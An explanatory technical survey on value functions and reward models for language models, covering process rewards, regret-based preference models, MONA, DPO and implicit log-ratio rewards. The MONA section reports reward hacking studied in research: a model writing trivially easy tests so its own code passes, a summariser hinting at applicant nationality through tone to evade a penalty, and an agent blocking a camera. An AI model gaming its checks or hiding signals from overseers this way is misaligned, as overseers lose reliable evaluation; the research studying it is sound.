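Xi and colleagues motivate the progress term with an agent that has to visit a login page before it can post a comment, even though this takes it away from the page where it will post. An accurate $Q$ would already give this action a high score, because the agent can't succeed without logging in. $Q$ and the advantage also rank the actions in a given state the same way, since they differ by $V$, which is the same for every action. Both terms of the loss are lowest when the scores equal the labels, so the progress term leaves the model's target unchanged. It puts more weight on getting the differences between successive scores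 right, which seems to help, since performance fell when Xi and colleagues removed the term.

The labels come from TD learning with generalized advantage estimation, so they don't require extra continuations. With no discounting, and with the outcome $R$ in place of the last score in the TD errors, they follow a backward rule like that of TC-λ:

$$\hat Q_T = R, \qquad \hat Q_t = (1-\lambda)\,q_t + \lambda\,\hat Q_{t+1}$$

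Suppose an agent takes three actions, the model scores them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the episode fails. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the setting Xi and colleagues used, the labels are about 0.05, 0.03 and 0, close to the plain Monte Carlo labels, which would all be 0. In the shopping task, which allows at most six turns, the outcome has at least 77% of the weight in every label.

Xi and colleagues compared these labels with Math-Shepherd's on three tasks, using beam search. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model at the largest search size.

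| Task | Sampling cost of Math-Shepherd's labels, relative to AgentPRM's | Math-Shepherd's labels | AgentPRM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 1.9 times | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 2.8 times | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| GSM8K (math) | 1.5 times | 70.1 | 73.4 |

AgentPRM's labels take less computation to produce and are at least as good here, but bootstrapping may not be the reason. AgentPRM learned from 16 separate episodes per task, while the Math-Shepherd version learned from the steps of a single episode, with 16 continuations from each. The Math-Shepherd version also used hard labels, which are 1 if any continuation succeeds. With 16 continuations, an action that succeeds 20% of the time gets a label of 1 in 97% of cases. The shopping test had 100 tasks, so a gap of 5.5 points could be due to chance.

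The case for using values to choose an agent's next action is strong, because what matters is how the episode will end. The case is weaker when people will read or rely on the steps themselves. For example, a student who copies out "there are 2 days in a day" has learned something false, even if the final answer is correct.

### Scoring steps without step labels or sampled endings

All the methods described so far need either judgements of individual steps or final answers that a program can check. In 2026, researchers found ways to avoid both requirements by using what a general-purpose model has already learned.

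Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, aim at correctness. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that an ordinary language model gives to each sign. Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be these probabilities after step $t$, scaled to add up to 1. The score for the hypothesis that the first error is at step $j$ is

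$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

The score for the hypothesis that there is no error is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the probabilities of a plus sign are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, each given plus signs on the earlier steps. The first error is then at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and at step 3 with probability 0.05. The probability that there is no error is the remaining 0.22, so the first error is most likely at step 2.

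To make these judgements more reliable, Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions into one prompt, so that earlier marked solutions serve as examples for later ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to propose the error positions with the highest joint score. They had to correct for the fact that the joint score became very high whenever the model proposed the same error position for every solution, regardless of where the errors actually were.

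With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method that marks one solution at a time averaged 37 on ProcessBench, and the trained model averaged 48. This is far below the 73.5 of the smaller Qwen model trained on filtered labels. In a best-of-8 test, however, the unsupervised model reached 60.1%, while nine models trained with labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model can be useful without locating errors precisely. The narrow range could also mean that the test hardly distinguishes between reward models.

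Without any outside check, the method also has no way to correct an error that the language model consistently fails to recognise.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, score each step of an agent's episode with a decision model, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The model receives the task and a log of the agent's actions and what followed each one. For each step, they ask it whether the step made progress toward completing the task, given the task and everything earlier in the log. One request covers the whole episode, and scoring 50 steps takes a few seconds.

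Progress in this sense is closer to an advantage than to correctness, but it is not a prediction, because the last line of the log shows whether the episode succeeded. Even so, Fan and colleagues found that in a simulation of household tasks, the scores mostly did not just repeat the outcome. The kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed episodes. In one task where all eight attempts failed, the agent still got high scores for opening the microwave and picking up a potato, and scores near zero for actions that did nothing.

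On the shopping task, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored low on average and searching scored high, even though the agent can't complete the task without buying something. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each action only with others of its kind. Adding the resulting scores to the training signal of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent raised its success rate from 59% to 72% on the shopping task and from 66% to 90% on household tasks.

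The method needs no labels for a new task, but the decision model may have learned from similar judgements in its training data, which nobody outside the company that sells the model knows.

The wording of the question determines what the score measures. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a decision model reads only the steps so far and answers whether step $k$ is correct. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.073 on average, and an adjustment based on 100 labeled examples reduced this difference to 0.011. Because the model doesn't need to see the ending, a program could ask this question while a response is still being written. Fan and colleagues include the outcome in the log, so their question can only be asked after an episode is over.

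## What people judge when they compare fragments of behaviour

The wording of a question affects both people's answers and a decision model's. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a game character and picks the better one. The choice may depend on the reward the character earned during each clip, or on how promising its situation was at the end. In the second case, a network trained on such choices learns something closer to a value than a reward, even if its developers call it a reward model.

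### Two models of a preference

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on comparisons of this kind. They assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. For two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ of equal length, the usual form of this assumption is

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_2} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

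where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry loss.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people respond to regret instead. The regret of an action is the expected return that the agent gives up by taking it instead of the best one, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{\tau} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

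$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

If chance plays no part in the task and there is no discounting, the values in the middle of the clip cancel. For a clip from $s_0$ to $s_L$, this leaves

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{\tau} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_L)\Big]$$

Regret therefore takes into account the partial return and also the values of the first and last states.

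Suppose a van on a grid loses 1 point for every move until it reaches its goal. Two clips each start five moves from the goal and last two moves. The van drives toward the goal in one clip and away from it in the other.

| | Toward the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between these clips, whereas the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the van that drives toward the goal.

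The two models also score lucky outcomes differently. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return but also positive regret, because it was a bad bet. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be worse than the safe option on average. An algorithm therefore can't learn from these preferences whether to gamble, but it can learn this from preferences based on regret.

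Preferences based on partial return also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 2 to every reward in the van example turns the penalty of −1 per move into a bonus of +1, which makes avoiding the goal forever the best policy. Yet both clips gain 4 points, so the predicted preference between them stays the same. *Models of human preference* proves that unlimited comparisons always identify the best policies if they are based on regret, but sometimes fail to if they are based on partial return.

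### What people chose

The same paper tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which fits real choices better. Participants learned to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. They then compared pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

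On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model was very accurate. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

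The difference between the models mattered most when data were scarce. With about 20 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the other model. With about 180 or more preferences, reward functions learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports further tests with new participants. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which clip people preferred when nobody had steered them toward either model.

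| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, "Which shows better behavior?" | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery game, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Space game, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret again predicted the choices better, though two of the groups were very small, and all the participants had learned the point values beforehand.

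These experiments mainly tested whether people could be steered toward one model. In the delivery game, ten people taught to compare partial returns agreed with that model 75.5% of the time, and ten taught to compare regret agreed with theirs 75.4% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at 4.2 on average, and the second group at 6.3. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers measurably toward partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no clear change.

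These results suggest that people look beyond the reward in a clip, but they don't establish that people judge the quality of decisions. The games described so far involved no chance, so a clip with lower regret also left the agent with better prospects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. With ten people per group, neither of their reworded questions clearly moved answers toward the intended model. A question about prospects, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved answers toward regret instead.

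### Whose forecast of the future?

Regret is defined by the best possible play, which the person comparing the clips may not know. A beginner at chess might prefer a clip in which a player captures a pawn, even if the capture allows checkmate three moves later. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace the optimal value with whatever the person expects to happen. A clip's appeal is then its bootstrapped return,

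$$\sum_{\tau} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_L)$$

where $V$ represents the person's beliefs about future reward, right or wrong. They show that an algorithm can still work out the person's goals from such choices, whatever those beliefs are. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret that includes a form of action value but assumes that people know less about how the environment works.

The disagreement disappears if people compare complete episodes that start in the same state and the transitions are deterministic. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so only the rewards differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences over whole episodes partly for this reason, although this makes it harder to work out which actions earned the reward.

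Two answers to the same prompt are complete episodes if the conversation ends there, but only fragments if it continues. In a longer conversation, someone might prefer a clarifying question to an immediate answer because the question is likely to lead to a better answer later. A reward model trained on that choice would learn to score the question partly by its expected consequences.

### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

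Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens when people respond to regret but developers assume partial return. Both models compare sums of some function over the two clips:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

In the partial-return model, $g$ is the reward, and in the regret model, it is the optimal advantage $A^*$. The training procedure is the same either way, so developers who think they are learning a reward function actually learn an approximation of $A^*$.

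The mistake is harmless if the approximation is perfect. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards can therefore earn at most 0 from any state, and only by always choosing the best actions. The discount factor doesn't change which actions are best.

In the van example, a move toward the goal scores 0 and a move away scores −2. This makes learning easier, because the agent can tell whether a move was good before it reaches the goal. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. But if $g$ is an advantage, the agent doesn't need Q-learning, since it can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

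The trouble comes from errors in the zero point, which comparisons of equally long clips can't determine. Suppose the learned scores in the van example are all 1.5 too high, so a move toward the goal scores +1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. The highest-scoring move still leads toward the goal. But driving one square forward and one square back now earns 1 point, so an agent that maximises total score will go back and forth forever.

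In general, if a loop has a positive total reward, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has an incentive to finish even in tasks where continuing would be better.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned function, maximising total score and choosing the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the difference went in the direction they had predicted from the best loop's total score and whether the best policy finished the task. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

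Shifting the scores so that the best action in each state scores exactly 0 removed the difference. If people were really reporting partial return, though, this shift would erase real differences in reward between states. A less drastic remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, with every later step scoring 0. This moved the best scores closer to 0 but did not fully correct them.

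Knox and colleagues also apply this argument to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, ignoring later turns in the conversation. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward. But if the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for those turns, so maximising it one turn at a time is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, and the paper reports no language-model experiment that tests which is right.

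The distinction would matter if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation. Preference training leaves the zero point for each prompt arbitrary, so a reward model's scores could happen to be mostly positive. The total would then reward a chatbot for prolonging the conversation.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

When people train an agent live by giving it positive or negative numbers, they may judge each action against what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people's numerical feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

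We would expect this if feedback resembles an advantage. In the two-branch example, the sound step's advantage shrank as the model learned to take that step more often. A trainer whose praise followed the advantage would praise the step less over time, much as parents stop applauding a child for walking. An algorithm that treated the praise as a reward would then rate the step lower than before.

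MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats the feedback $f_t$ as an estimate of the advantage. In its basic form, it changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. When praise fades to zero, the policy stops changing. The algorithm provably converges to a local optimum when feedback depends on the policy in this way, and it has been used to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

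Regret in the earlier experiments measures actions against the best possible policy, so an action's regret doesn't change as the learner improves. The two findings are compatible because a trainer who follows one learner over time has a natural baseline that someone comparing two isolated clips lacks.

### Learning a policy straight from the comparisons

If preferences reflect regret, learning a reward function first is unnecessary. It also takes a lot of computation, because the predicted preferences depend on $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which change every time training adjusts the reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) avoids this step by training the policy directly.

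Their method uses a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness, with weight $\eta$. In this version, the optimal policy and its advantage determine each other:

$$A^*(s,a) = \eta \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives a prediction that contains only the policy's own probabilities. Without discounting, it is

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\eta\sum_{\tau_1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \eta\sum_{\tau_2} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

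Suppose $\eta = 1$ and each clip has two actions. The policy assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the actions in the preferred clip, and 0.4 and 0.5 to those in the other clip. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the predicted probability of the observed preference is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. Training raises this probability by making the preferred clip's actions more likely relative to the other clip's. The zero-point problem can't arise, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

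The method depends on people judging fragments by regret. If they actually judge by partial return, the method will train the policy to favour actions with high immediate reward, even when those actions lead to bad situations. It also produces no separate reward function that developers could reuse if the environment changed.

### MONA: replacing later rewards with a forecast

In the work described so far, people's forecasts affect their feedback whether or not the developers intend it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) asks people for forecasts on purpose, to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and a person who checks each action may see nothing wrong.

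Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because of the reward that follows later. In simplified notation, it chooses the action that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term with an overseer's approval, $r^A$:

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

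The approval thus acts as a value function. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. The code's reward was based on the share of the model's own tests it passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

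With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second task easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards without letting the reward for the code influence how the model wrote tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the thorough tests.

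The approval can't safely come from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, because they depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and they penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while MONA did not. When they based MONA's approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hints returned.

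MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers to the tests. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

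*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests approval from a trained model in a gridworld from the original MONA paper, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera to collect the extra reward, but it also became much worse at the intended task. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, so longer training might recover some of the lost performance.

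## Value functions read from a language model's own probabilities

*Contrastive Preference Learning* computes an advantage from a policy's log-probabilities. A similar calculation is possible in RLHF because training penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model. For the best policy under that penalty, each token's advantage can be computed from the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A language model can therefore in principle serve as its own value function, without the separate score output of an ordinary reward model.

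### The best policy under a penalty

RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The solution, as *Direct Preference Optimization* gives it, is

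$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check this, solve the first formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the products sum to 1. Raising a response's reward from 0 to 1 multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly.

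### Soft values

The quantity $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest score the objective can reach for a prompt. The same calculation works from any prefix $s$ and gives the soft value:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

The expectation is over the reference model's continuations, but the result is the value of the prefix under the optimal policy, minus the remaining penalties.

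Suppose the reference model has a 10% chance of reaching a reward of 1 from some prefix, and otherwise gets 0. Its average reward is 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, the soft value is $\log(0.1e + 0.9)$, or about 0.16, and the optimal policy raises the success rate only to 23% and incurs a penalty of 0.07. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is lighter and the soft value is about 0.77. The optimal policy then succeeds almost every time and incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$.

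In the two-branch example, with the original model as the reference, the values are as follows:

| Prefix | Ordinary average | Soft value, $\beta = 1$ | Soft value, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| After the sound step | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| After the flawed step | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

A value of 0.84 after the flawed step is right for the optimal policy, which would nearly always recover, but it is a poor guide to how the original model would do. The soft value approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ grows and the highest reward that any continuation can reach as $\beta$ shrinks.

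### The log-ratio as an advantage

The optimal policy's probability for the next token is the reference probability times $e^{(V_{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{soft}}(s_t))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V_{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{soft}}(s_t)$$

At the last token, the final reward replaces $V_{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1})$. The right-hand side is the change in value that the token brings about, which is its advantage. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel:

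$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - V_{\text{soft}}(x)$$

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy in the two-branch example takes the sound step with probability 0.74 instead of 0.6. The logarithm of 0.74/0.6 is 0.21, which equals the rise in soft value from 0.725 to 0.935 after that step. A correct ending adds another 0.065, so the total rise is 0.275, which equals the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.725.

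Rafailov and colleagues derive this relation for single tokens and conclude from it that the logits of any language model, the raw outputs it turns into probabilities, are optimal action values for some reward function, though not necessarily a sensible one. This follows because the formula that turns logits into probabilities is the same one that turns soft action values into the optimal policy.

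### Direct preference optimization

Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is then

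$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is ordinary reward-model training with the total log-ratio as the score. The network that computes the score is also the optimal policy for it, so developers can skip the reinforcement learning.

That derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same loss from a model in which every token has its own reward, because the value of the starting state cancels in the same way. They also prove that for any token-level reward function, some log-ratio function implies the same preferences and the same best policy.

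The proof relies on potential-based shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward for some function $\Phi$ of the prefix. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of a response, these additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt $x$. Comparisons of whole responses therefore can't show whether the reward came at the end or earlier in the response. Of these equivalent reward functions, DPO represents the one in which each token's reward is its advantage.

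The theory also explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. The total log-ratio, averaged over responses from the reference model, is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble the model's own output and tend to lose probability, though less than the rejected responses do. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning, the preferred responses kept positive log-ratios.

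It is less clear whether trained models assign sensible credit to single tokens. In one hand-picked example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. A DPO model's log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors. In another hand-picked example, from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave several wrong tokens lower scores but scored most tokens almost alike.

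*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. It attributes this to token scores from early in training, because the ranking of tokens keeps changing before it settles. But any ranking gets closer to its final order as training nears its end, so the settling doesn't show that the final ranking is right.

One method gives each token its own weight in the DPO loss, based on the token's current log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. In one setting, it raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, from 8.2 to 6.9. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) also splits the total by token and adds token-level terms to the loss.

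### Process rewards from labels on whole solutions

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, apply the same idea to reasoning. They define the reward of a whole solution as its total log-ratio, train it on final-answer labels, and use the running sum after $t$ tokens as the score of a prefix:

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} \mid s_{t+1}\big]$$

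The second equality is their theorem: the running sum is the soft value of the prefix, with the model's own total $r_\theta$ as the reward. The proof is short. For a finished solution, $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ is the probability ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest. Averaging the second ratio over the reference model's continuations gives

$$\sum_{\text{rest}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest}) \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{rest})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest})} = \sum_{\text{rest}} \pi_\theta(\text{rest}) = 1$$

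Only the ratio for the prefix remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, because the proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. It guarantees that the prefix scores agree with the model's totals, but not that the totals measure correctness. Yuan and colleagues also call $q_t$ an exact expectation of the reward, although it is an average of exponentials. They argue that $q_t$ could be more accurate than labels from sampled continuations because it lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. However, the ordinary average does not underestimate the value under the policy that writes the continuations. The soft value $q_t$ is higher because it belongs to a different policy.

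The running sum starts at 0 for every problem, however easy or hard. This is a poor fit for one of their losses, a cross-entropy that treats $\sigma(r_\theta)$ as the probability that a solution is correct. If the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time, the average of $r_\theta$ over its correct solutions can't exceed $\beta \log(1/0.9)$. At their setting of $\beta = 0.05$, this limit is 0.005, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 50.1%. The scores can rank solutions to the same problem, but they can't be calibrated probabilities across problems.

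Choosing among solutions only requires ranking them. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight solutions to each of 33,000 math problems. They tested the trained model by having it choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three other models, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. The average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with cross-entropy, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd's method on the same problems. Collecting data and training took about 39 times as much computation with Math-Shepherd's method as with the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not improve it.

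Even before the training, the Llama model scored 45.8% on the same test using only the log-probabilities it assigned to each step.

### Why correct totals don't settle the parts

If the totals were right for every possible response, each token's share would be right too, because the probabilities of whole responses determine all the next-token probabilities. But training covers only a few responses per problem, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit such data equally well. The division a model learns may then reflect formatting or other accidental correlates of success.

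The two-branch example shows how this can happen. Suppose every training pair compares a correct solution that opens with the sound step to an incorrect one that opens with the flawed step. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy fits these pairs, but so does a model that raises the probability of the sound step from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing afterwards. The table splits each total log-ratio into the first step and the rest.

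| Solution | Optimal policy | Model that changes only the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step, correct answer | 0.21 + 0.07 | 0.29 + 0 |
| Flawed step, incorrect answer | −0.43 − 0.30 | −0.71 + 0 |
| Sound step, incorrect answer | 0.21 − 0.93 | 0.29 + 0 |

Apart from rounding, the totals in the first two rows differ by 1 in both columns, so the DPO loss is the same. The models differ completely on the third kind of solution, which is not in the data.

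An experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that real log-ratio models have this problem. Accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after training with DPO and to 28.6% after training with cross-entropy. A trained model's probability for a solution is the reference probability times $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, so accuracy would have risen if every correct solution had a higher total $r_\theta$ than every incorrect one. The trained models had probably moved probability to incorrect texts unlike any in the training data, which would mean that those texts had high totals.

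*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that even the totals depend heavily on exact wording. The researchers trained log-ratio models and models with an explicit score output on the same preferences. In one test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the log-ratio models were right only about 2% of the time.

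Guessing would give 50%, so the log-ratio models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrases. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of the others at that position, including synonyms. A score computed from internal representations avoids this, because sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

The log-ratio models' disadvantage was smaller on ordinary chat data. After training on general preferences, they were right 65% of the time on similar data, compared with 75% for explicit models. On math and code, which were new subjects, the log-ratio models did better, at 72% compared with 62%. These tests concern whole responses, so they don't measure how well either kind of model divides credit among tokens.

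### Supervising every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it at every token. Their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) scores the first $t$ tokens by the average log-ratio so far,

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

and compares each score with the final outcome $z$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

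$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z \log \sigma\big(\bar v(t) - m\big) + (1-z)\log\big(1 - \sigma(\bar v(t) + m)\big)\Big]$$

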